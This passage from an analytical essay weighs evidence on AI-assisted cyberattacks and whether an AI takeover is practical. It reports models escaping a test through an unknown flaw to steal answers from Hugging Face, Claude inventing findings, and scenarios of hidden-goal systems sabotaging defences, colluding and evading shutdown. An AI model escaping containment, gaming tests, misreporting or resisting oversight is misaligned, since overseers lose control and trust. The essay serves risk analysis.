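Forescout also tried the eight models on real software, an old version of a program that runs login pages for public Wi-Fi. Each model had five runs to find a serious flaw. Claude succeeded in three runs, Gemini and DeepSeek in one each, and the other five models in none. A single run of Gemini would probably have suggested that the task was beyond it. If its true success rate is one in five and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is

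1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67 in five runs, and 1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99 in twenty.

Repeated runs also produce false alarms, and every model in this test reported at least one flaw that was not real. Checking such reports used to take an expert's time, but when Forescout examined the latest version of the program, it left much of the checking to AI as well. A specialised set of agents raised 72 alerts and discarded 66 of them. Another agent tested the remaining six against a running copy and confirmed two real flaws that nobody had reported. In one of the earlier runs, Claude had found a third flaw that the company's researchers had missed when they examined the code by hand.

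Money was hardly an obstacle. All the test tasks together cost less than $0.70 with DeepSeek, though Claude was much more expensive. Failed runs on an attacker's own computer also attract no attention, so even a mildly patient attacker could go well beyond the limit of five tries.

### Doubts about an AI-run spying campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

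Many security specialists did not believe Anthropic's claim about the attack, or did not think it mattered. *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Ars Technica, 2025) collected their objections. The researcher Dan Tentler refused to accept that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Critics also noted that the attackers had used widely available hacking tools and had mostly failed, and that Anthropic had published no technical traces for outsiders to check. Anthropic admitted that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, and said this was an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

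The complaint about missing evidence was fair, because without the traces outsiders had to take the 80 to 90% figure on trust. It is also not obvious how to measure a share of the work. The other objections are weaker as arguments that AI cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Attackers have no reason to build new tools if the old ones work, and a low success rate can still produce breaches when the attacker can try 30 organisations. Tentler's objection assumes that attackers are no better at elicitation than everyone else, but a state group has more time and more reason to become good at it than most users do.

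The next table sets out the attacker behind each of these claims. The last row describes the campaign that the sceptics were doubting.

| Claim | Models | Operator | Computing budget | Runs | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, January 2025 | Gemini, up to 2024 | Government hackers of varying skill | Not known | As many as each hacker wanted | A public chatbot, and whatever else the hackers had |
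| OpenAI, October 2025 | OpenAI's models of 2025 | State-linked and criminal hackers, some of them unsophisticated | Not known | As many as each hacker wanted | The same |
| Forescout, 2025 | Available February to April 2025 | Researchers playing an opportunist with some knowledge | Mostly free accounts; several hours for some exploits | Up to five per task | Chat only; a person ran every command |
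| Forescout, 2026 | Newer models, up to early 2026 | Researchers playing an inexperienced attacker | From under $0.70 per model | Up to five per task | A command line and analysis programs |
| Doubts about Anthropic's account, November 2025 | Claude, as of September 2025 | A state-sponsored group | Not published | About 30 targets | Standard hacking tools, which the model ran |

Only Forescout fixed the number of runs in advance, and nobody in the table stated a full computing budget. Most of the entries for Google and OpenAI are unknown because the companies were observing other people's attacks.

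### What a larger budget buys

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), its researchers ran seven models on this network, all released between August 2024 and February 2026. They deliberately varied the budget, up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

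With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, which would raise 9.8 steps to about 15.6. The gain was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the budget, so each further improvement requires more tokens than the last, but the researchers saw no point where more tokens stopped helping. Increasing the budget required no particular skill from the operator.

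The best single run reached 22 steps, well above any model's average, and an attacker needs only one good run. The claim that no model had completed the whole attack was still correct in March 2026. In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, had completed it in three of ten attempts.

These networks were easier to break into than well-defended real ones because nobody was watching for intruders, so the model could make clumsy moves without raising an alarm. The results therefore don't show that a model could break into a carefully guarded bank. But models have since broken into outside systems by accident. IBM describes how OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. By late 2026, the general claim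 that AI cannot carry out an intrusion on its own was false. More limited claims, about particular targets or about attackers with little money, may still be true.

### A hundred thousand flaws

Finding more flaws with AI does not necessarily lead to a wave of attacks. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws for 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in another count for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching, but it found evidence of attacks on only about 1.4% of the flaws.

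Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, in the first half of the year. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the VulnCheck study, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", according to The Next Web. He thought it was more likely, for now, to help defenders than attackers.

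The 1.4% share is good evidence against the prediction that attackers would use every new flaw as soon as somebody found it, but much weaker evidence that the number of attacks has stayed the same. If the total number of flaws grows, the same share means more exploited flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first six months, or about 83 a month. By mid-November, VulnCheck's total for the year was 1,363. If it counted both figures the same way, the rate since July was about 190 a month, although the share had hardly changed.

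Other counts show smaller increases. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. By Google's stricter count, attackers exploited 141 flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks these numbers, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because more organisations may now register flaws, which increases the number of records without any change in the software or the attackers.

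The 1.4% share also depends on both what attackers can do and what they choose to do. A criminal who already has one reliable way into a company has little use for a thousand more. Old flaws still work on machines that nobody has updated, and using a stolen password may take less effort than any exploit. Attackers therefore ignore most flaws, and probably would even if exploiting them were easy. In the equation P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt), the 1.4% mainly reflects P(attempt), while Forescout and the AI Security Institute measured P(success | attempt).

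What AI can do and what attackers are seen doing with it can differ for years. Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, notes that in a US government competition in the summer of 2024, an AI agent found and fixed a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, without human help. A few months later, Google wrote that it saw no hackers developing novel capabilities with AI, which was accurate as far as anyone knows.

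Attackers can move quickly when a flaw gives access to something valuable. An AI research agent discovered a serious flaw, announced in February 2026, in software from the security company BeyondTrust. Greig reports that Google saw one group exploit it within four days and five more within a week. For exploited flaws in general, the median time between publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

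### The PHP flaws and the Binance theft

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of them leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before websites could be fixed. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites.

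Five days after the fixes came out, SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. Nobody had reported mass attacks on real sites. The break-ins showed that the attack was possible, but it is harder to say why it had not spread. Site owners may have installed the fixes in time, the exploits may have been unreliable on ordinary servers, or criminals may have been busy with something more profitable. Five days is also much shorter than the median of 80 days. The early lack of attacks helped site owners who needed a few days to update, but it could not show that those who never updated were safe.

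In another case that month, the attackers succeeded and AI seems to have mattered little. The Record reported in November that hackers had stolen about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation, the attackers spent months preparing, which included holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive whom The Jerusalem Post interviewed for *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), pointed out that the tool belonged to Binance and argued that none of the other steps needed AI.

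Segal is probably right about this theft, since a state with trained hackers and months to spend could carry out such thefts before chatbots existed. But that does not show that AI would be useless to a weaker attacker. The people who would gain most from a model's help are those who could not have organised the sham interviews without it, and the Binance case provides no evidence about them. The case does show a risk that every claim in the table leaves out. The claims are all about the AI that an attacker has, but the hackers got into Binance partly through an AI tool that the company had installed and given access to its own systems.

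## Do limits on computation and experiment rule out an AI takeover?

Arguments about novices who make mistakes or lone attackers who lose patience don't apply to an AI system acting alone, so people who think a takeover is impractical mostly argue that some tasks are too hard for any intelligence.

People who argue that limits on computation and experiment rule out an AI takeover usually have one scenario in mind. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for some two decades, described a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) that designs molecular machines, gets unsuspecting people to make the first of them, and eventually kills everyone within the same second. He called this a lower bound because he thought a real superintelligence would do at least as well. Critics have answered that no computer could work out such designs in advance,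 so the system would need decades of experiments.

### The intractability argument

A computational physicist who studies semiconductors has argued in detail that the plan requires intractable calculations, which would take far too long on any computer that anyone could build. The argument has four premises:

1. Every computer has limited time, and a system plotting in secret has less, since its operators would notice if it spent half its computing power on molecules.
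2. Nobody can calculate the exact behaviour of matter except in very small systems, so the AI has to approximate, and approximations contain errors.
3. The AI also lacks facts about the particular materials, people and places involved.
4. The plan has several steps, and each must work within the first few tries, with hardly any experiments.

The physicist concludes, with more than 99% confidence, that at least one step is beyond practical computation and the plan fails.

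The evidence for the second premise comes from the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED, and transistors depend on it. Physicists know the equation that governs it, but can't solve it exactly for ordinary materials. If they represent space as a three-dimensional grid with K points along each dimension, describing N electrons takes about K³ᴺ numbers. For a salt crystal with 28 electrons and only ten points along each dimension, that is 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

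Physicists therefore approximate. The time that one common method needs grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and for a more accurate method it grows with the fourth power. The physicist gives a simplified comparison for one supercomputer:

| Electrons | Faster method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

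The faster method is often wrong by a factor of two. The more accurate one still misses the band gap of diamond, a simple crystal, by 8%. Nobody can currently guarantee an answer within 1% for an arbitrary material.

This is good evidence against a machine that calculates everything exactly, but weaker evidence about approximations, because the errors in the best current method show only what people have found so far, like the historical work factor in cryptography. The physicist believes that mathematics limits how accurate anyone can be in a given time, which is plausible, but nobody knows where the limit is. Critics of Yudkowsky's story used to say that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold, but in 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins very well without simulating the physics. The physicist replies that success on one problem doesn't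 show that another is equally easy, and that laboratories still use AlphaFold alongside experiments.

Stephen Wolfram makes a more general version of the argument in the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* He holds that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nothing, including an AI, can predict their behavior with much less computation than the systems themselves perform. He doesn't think this makes science impossible, because even irreducible systems have some predictable features. An attacker might need to predict only those features.

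The 99% figure is less bold than it sounds. The physicist thinks a superintelligence could probably manage two of the plan's five steps. If each of the other three independently had a 20% chance of being tractable, the chance that all three were would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. The steps are not independent, though, because a better way to approximate molecules would help with several of them. Much of the difficulty also comes from the goal of killing every human at the same moment. A system whose goal was only lasting control would not need to do that.

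### The trial-and-error argument

If calculation isn't enough, the system has to experiment. *Contra EY*, a 2022 essay, argues that an AI system would therefore need at least thirty years before it could do without human labour. Its premises are that simulation can't replace experiments on a new kind of machine, that people would have to carry out the experiments until robots could, and that truly new technologies have taken people about thirty years or more to develop.

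This claim is about timing. The essay predicts AI with general human abilities around 2040 and says that Yudkowsky's prediction will probably come true in the long run. A reader who remembers only that takeover "needs decades of trial and error" could easily think the essay rejects that prediction.

The thirty-year figure comes from a list of inventions. Aeroplanes took 27 years from the Wright brothers' first work to mass production, submarines took 63 from a working prototype to sinking a warship, and messenger RNA vaccines took 36. The essay sets aside faster projects, such as a fighter aircraft that Lockheed designed and built in 143 days, because they drew on decades of earlier work. That seems fair, but the figures depend heavily on the chosen start and end dates. The Wright brothers had a successful prototype after four years, and an attacker might not need the mass production that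 took another 23. The essay counts forty years for the atomic bomb by starting with Einstein's paper on relativity, but counting from the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 gives less than seven.

A commenter on the essay added that inventors had neglected some of these problems for long periods or had to wait for better materials. The dates therefore include years when hardly anyone was trying, and they don't show how much of that time the experiments required.

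*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* gives a better reason to expect that an AI would need experiments. Engineers can often build a complicated electronic device that works the first time, but only because others have already tested every component thoroughly. Nobody has tested the components of a new kind of molecular machine. Parts of the AlphaFold discussion in *Contra EY* are out of date. For example, the essay says that AlphaFold could not predict how several proteins fit together, but a version released in 2024 can do so for many proteins.

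### Stepping outside the model

When a proof shows that an attack is intractable, security engineers commonly object that it covers only the attacker it describes. For example, a cipher may be secure against anyone who sees only the encrypted messages, but someone who measures how long the device takes to encrypt them may be able to recover the key, even though the proof is correct.

In one of the physicist's examples, an employee of an AI company sets a password that keeps a model off the internet, then chats with the model for a week. The physicist argues that the model could not deduce the password from the chat and get it right on the first guess. If the password is a childhood cat's name, chosen by a stranger, the conversation contains practically no information about it, and more computing power wouldn't help. This seems right, but the model could instead look for a flaw in the login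 software or persuade the employee to open the connection. The physicist accepts that hacking would be the smarter method and says that the example only illustrates a task that is beyond any computer.

Another reply is that hard problems can have easy instances. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every large map. But if the cities lie on a circle, the shortest route follows the circle. A proof that a class of problems is hard is usually about the worst cases as the problem gets larger, so it doesn't establish whether the case an attacker cares about is hard.

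An attacker may not need an exact answer. No computer can work out perfect play in chess, but a world champion will still beat nearly everybody. Nobody can predict in detail how water will swirl in a pipe, but engineers can design working plumbing without that calculation.

The strength of these replies depends on whether there is an easy route that also causes the harm. A designer who uses only predictable parts may find that none of them can cause it. General results about hard problems don't show whether such a route exists, and neither does the fact that some instances are easy.

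### "It would find another way"

The physicist answers the objection about stepping outside the model by asking people who believe that a workable plan exists to show one. Suppose somebody claims that an AI system confined to a computer could kill everyone on Earth within a minute by producing a burst of gamma rays, and a critic proves that this is absurd. The first person can reply that the system is much cleverer than the critic and would think of something else. No proof could defeat that reply, even though some tasks really are impossible.

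In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, make a similar complaint about a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They mostly criticise the book's theory of what AI systems will want. They argue that a theory with predictions about superintelligence but none about earlier systems can't be tested in time. It would help here too if people who expect a superintelligence to need few experiments said what weaker systems should already be able to do with few.

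Refuting takeover plans one at a time can never prove that no plan would work. For that, a sceptic needs a limit that applies to all of them, whereas a single working example would prove that some plan can succeed. Neither such a limit nor a working example is available. The reply that an AI "would find another way" is a reason to distrust a sceptic's confidence, but it is not much evidence that another way exists.

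Anybody who had a workable takeover plan would have a strong reason not to publish it, so the lack of a convincing published plan is only weak evidence that there isn't one. For a similar reason, SecureBio's researchers can't publicly prove their premise about the simplest route to a biological weapon.

### One plan and all plans

The physicist chose Yudkowsky's story because it was the plan a leading pessimist offered after twenty years of thought. If that plan is intractable, the physicist argues, perhaps they all are. How far the refutation extends depends on why the plan fails. If it fails because nobody can design unfamiliar machines without experiments, every plan that needs such machines has the same problem. But an attacker can strike at different times if the plan fails only because nobody can coordinate a simultaneous strike on the whole planet.

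The analysis also shows only that Yudkowsky's lower bound on what a superintelligence could do was wrong, without setting an upper bound. The physicist acknowledges this, saying that the analysis doesn't show that world domination is beyond computation and that people should study simpler plans.

Both arguments assume a rather specific attacker. Some of the entries below are inferences from the examples each side uses.

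| | Intractability argument | Trial-and-error argument |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Kill everyone at once | Do without human labour, then remove people |
| Time | Days or weeks | At least thirty years |
| Attempts | The first few, with hardly any experiments | As many as people will carry out |
| Computing power | Limited, and hidden from the operators | Plentiful, but not enough to replace experiments |
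| Physical work | People who don't know its purpose | People first, robots later |
| Cost of failure | Discovery and a human response | The same |

Neither argument covers a plan that needs no new technology. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes) that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them, since they might come to rival human civilisation in population and resources. Such systems wouldn't have to solve a design problem that people can't. Critics of this scenario have to argue that human resistance and the machines' dependence on industry would prevent it.

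*Contra EY* also considers an AI system that doesn't care about its own survival and tricks governments into a nuclear war. The essay plays this down because people could cause such a war without AI, so AI would only "somewhat increase the risks" in the short term. But by accepting any increase, the essay concedes that the thirty-year estimate doesn't apply to every route to catastrophe.

The physicist's more modest conclusion holds up better against these objections. A plan that needs experiments takes longer, and it gives the system more chances to make mistakes and people more chances to notice. The physicist therefore suggests watching for the experiments.

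### Four days or 440 years

The thirty-year estimate assumes that the time people needed is a reasonable guide to the time an AI system would need. A recent result in mathematics shows that such comparisons can be badly wrong.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents proved that it can, in a fluid under a smooth outside force, 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. In working time that is

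10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours,

or 440 years for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. This is a rough ceiling, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem during the run.

Other measures give very different results. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words, which would take a person writing 2,000 words a day, 250 days a year, about 200,000 years. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or about $15,000 for each of the 440 "working years".

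None of these figures is the true amount of effort, because many agents presumably repeated each other's mistakes, and OpenAI replaced the model with a better-trained version partway through, so an hour at the start was not equivalent to an hour at the end. Fewer than 100 agents had needed about 50 hours for a related problem about fluids without friction, or only two and a half working years in total.

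RAND's grades of attacker have the same problem. RAND gives an OC4 attacker 100 people for a year. The Navier–Stokes run used more working time than that, stayed within OC4's budget, and finished in the several days allowed to an OC1 hobbyist. So even if an attack "would take a team of experts centuries", an attacker with a few million dollars and a strong enough model might still be able to carry it out. Expert opinion was also a poor guide to what was possible. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes", said Diego Córdoba, one of the mathematicians whose methods the result relied on.

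This result doesn't show, though, that 10,000 agents could develop a new physical technology in four days. The agents could test a mathematical idea by reasoning about it, and a wrong idea wasted only computing time. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the finished proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People still had to confirm that the statement in Lean was the one they cared about, but nobody had to wait for anything to grow, cool or wear out. The agents also started from a strategy that Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing.

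Physical experiments take their own time. Cells divide at their own rate, and according to an engineer whom *Contra EY* quotes, a complex computer chip takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to pass through a factory that is already equipped to make it. A simple model separates the two kinds of work. If a project needs T years of human thinking and E years of waiting for experiments, and an AI system thinks s times as fast, the project takes

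E + T/s years.

In "Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis", an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person. At that speed, a thirty-year project with 25 years of thinking and five of experiments would need only about 22 hours of thinking, but it would still take five years. If experiments had accounted for 20 of the thirty years, it would take 20. Beyond a certain point, faster thinking saves almost no time because the experiments still take just as long.

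Each Navier–Stokes agent averaged about 41 tokens a second, perhaps twelve times the speed of speech and far short of 10,000 times. Most of the agents' advantage came from working in parallel, which helps less when each thought depends on the one before.

But better thinking can also reduce E. A good scientist learns more from each experiment and runs several at once, except when the design of one depends on the result of another. The system could also find things in existing data that people have missed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would have to run some physical tests but doubt that these would delay it much. *Contra EY* predicts that the experiments would take decades. The disagreement is mostly about the size of E, and a list of historical dates can't settle it because the time between those dates includes thinking, neglect and shortages of money as well as experiments.

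Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes that researchers make progress by choosing a specific technology, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control, and then estimating how long development would take. Its example is a probe that travels between stars and copies itself, and an estimate for that technology could be published without worry.

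## Do human defences and the need for industry make AI takeover impractical?

Karnofsky's scenario needs no new technology, so limits on computation and experiment don't rule it out. But his AI systems would still have to overcome human opposition. Sceptics argue that AI depends on an economy that people run, that people would notice a takeover and switch the AI off, that defenders will have strong AI too, and that killing everyone is physically very hard.

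Several of these arguments are replies to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, companies and governments come to trust an AI system that secretly has other goals. The system covers open land with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

### Machines that need people

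AI systems need electricity, cooling, repairs and eventually new chips, and people run the power stations, mines and factories that supply them. A system that killed those people would soon stop working, and it could not quickly build replacements. Critics of takeover stories point out that the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and that a chip factory costs billions of dollars.

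This is a good reason to think an AI system would still need people soon after it appeared. But a system could have lasting control over people while relying on their work, as governments do. The argument therefore bears much more on how soon an AI system could kill everyone than on whether it could take control. It also assumes that the system turns on people early, whereas the one in *AI 2027* waits until it has the robots and factories it needs.

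While an AI system still needs people, they have some power over it. Critics add that governments could freeze the money it uses to pay helpers and blockade any territory it held. They doubt that text or video could inspire the loyalty that Napoleon did, and note that a system with a human front man would depend on him. These are serious obstacles for a system that acts openly and is opposed by most governments, but they matter much less if its helpers think they are working for an ordinary customer.

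Intelligence may also bring less power than takeover stories assume. One researcher argues that people get most of their power from their society's accumulated knowledge, and from whether others employ, pay and trust them. He compares a Stone Age genius, who might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, with a person of average ability in a rich country today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. People may refuse to employ, pay or trust an AI system. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

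That is a strong argument against a single system somewhat cleverer than a person. It weakens as the number of copies grows, and the same researcher accepts that AI systems as capable as a million human civilisations could probably take over. Between these extremes, a lot depends on how quickly AI's share of the world's thinking grows. If that share stayed small for decades, people would have time to practise stopping small attempts to seize power.

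The need for human labour may also shrink before any AI system attempts a takeover. RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", although it expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings and thinks existing security practices could reduce the risk. Because the protection that human labour gives may change over time, an estimate of it needs a date, as does an estimate of the cost of breaking DES.

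### Would people notice and switch it off?

Switching off an AI system is easy if it runs in one building and its operators know what it is doing. It is much harder if copies are running in many data centres in several countries. Somebody has to notice the attempt, trace it to the AI system, get the people in charge to agree on a response, and carry out one that works in time. If each of these four steps has a 90% chance of success, given success at the ones before, the chance of stopping the attempt is

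0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

The 90% is invented, but it shows that people could be good at every step and still fail to stop one attempt in three.

RAND has tested part of this process in a role-playing exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. The designers had written that spread into the scenario, so the exercise is not evidence that AI agents could achieve it. The difficulty of deciding whom to blame is more informative, since it could arise in any attack with an unclear source.

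Stopping a system that had spread worldwide could also be very harmful. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three extreme measures that one country might take quickly and alone: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools. A pulse or a shutdown would badly hurt the people it was meant to protect, so a government would want to be very sure before ordering one, and might never do so against a system that caused only moderate trouble. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) call for comprehensive emergency plans for AI systems that escape human oversight. Participants in the exercise also wanted a detailed plan before any crisis.

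The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

Axios adds that some AI agents have nonetheless acted autonomously and maliciously. OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, which shows that a company can fail to contain a model even in its own tests. Outsiders may not hear about such events. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* illustrates the risk of underreporting with two more incidents, one at the software library RubyGems in May 2026 and one at an Australian government health portal in June.

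These incidents are weak evidence about takeover. OpenAI's models broke in to steal the answers to a test, not to gain lasting control of anything, and even a model that escaped from every test might be unable to keep power stations running or hold out against governments for years. The break-in is, however, evidence against the assumption that developers can always contain a model. The "switch it off" argument is also somewhat weaker if companies report such events late or not at all, because the people who would have to act may not know about them.

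### When defenders have AI too

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI system enormous powers while everyone else's capabilities stay roughly the same. He points out that the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings.

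He estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, prompt warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together that makes

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A person with measles infects up to about 18 others if nobody is immune. Buterin's measures combined would reduce that to about one, the point at which an outbreak stops growing. This estimate multiplies the effects of the measures, which assumes that they work independently and that nearly everyone has them. Buterin concedes that some of them may be unrealistic to deploy soon in today's world, but replies that *AI 2027* describes a different world.

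Although Buterin doesn't expect people to win such a war cleanly, he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI system that already holds a powerful position. This is plausible for a system with a lot to lose, but the deterrent would be much weaker for one that expected its developers to replace it soon anyway.

Buterin's defences have three preconditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security without being controlled by the hostile system. The system must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Buterin is optimistic about defending against hacking because he thinks developers will eventually use AI to find all the serious flaws in critical software before they release it. The PHP flaws of October 2026 partly fit that prediction. Researchers using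 AI found them first, but the developers had released the software long before, and each site owner still had to install the fix. Buterin also wants people to have their own AI systems, loyal to them, that warn them of manipulation.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepts that careful preparation could foil any particular attack and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his story. But the defenders would need a strong AI on their side, and in his scenario nobody learns to build a trustworthy one in time. The best systems there all have goals of their own and would sabotage any defences that mattered. He also fears that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but at least one would still need a trustworthy system, and he expects that making a system trustworthy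 would delay a company by more than three months.

Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that building physical infrastructure takes years, so six months might not matter much. Kokotajlo and Davidson could each be right about a different kind of attack. A defender who starts six months late loses a tenth of the available time if the attacker needs five years to build factories and drones, but six months could decide an attack that consists of breaking into computers.

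More rival AI systems don't necessarily make people safer either. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that several misaligned systems might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter thought that one of these systems might prefer a deal with people, but a third replied that people would have no means of enforcing it. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone will build the defences in time. He asked why, if defensive AI keeps ahead of harmful AI, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

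*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a more optimistic RAND paper, which holds that engineers can design practical safeguards for US infrastructure against a future superintelligence. Such safeguards would have one large advantage over efforts to give AI systems good goals, as they would also work against a state or company that used an obedient system to seize power.

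### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three RAND researchers asked whether an AI system could kill every human if it tried. Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by considering nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

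People are numerous and live almost everywhere, which makes the last few extremely hard to reach. With a world population of about 8.1 billion, a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave

8.1 × 10⁹ × 0.0001 = 810,000 survivors.

Vermeer writes that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 alive, an attacker would have to kill about 99.99995% of humanity.

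The team concluded that even all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, and that people could adapt to ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles. They thought a pandemic could plausibly cause extinction, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make it uninhabitable. The AI would have to get them made without international monitors stopping it.

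RAND found that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause and could not happen by accident, but it did not find extinction infeasible. It found that an AI system would have to aim to cause extinction, control the necessary physical systems, be able to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and be able to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer considers it plausible that somebody could build such a system, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain danger.

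The RAND study assumes a patient attacker that has already decided to kill everyone. This assumption favours the attacker, but killing everyone is also much harder than taking over. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) makes this objection using the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which led the Netherlands to surrender after killing 1,150 people, about 0.013% of its population of nine million. RAND would count an attack that killed 99.99% of people as a failure. An AI system that had gained control could take as long as it liked to pursue its other goals.

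The objection is right about the difference in goals, but the Dutch example makes takeover look too easy. Germany had already invaded with an army that could occupy the country, and an AI system would need a substitute for that army. The Observatory suggests that the system could recruit people by manipulating their beliefs or by hiring them with stolen money, which again raises the question of how long they would keep obeying it.

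According to the Observatory, the full RAND report also sees a serious risk that AI could deceive officials with authority over nuclear weapons or gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems. RAND ruled these out as extinction threats because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, but that reasoning offers little reassurance about catastrophes short of extinction.

### AI as a normal technology

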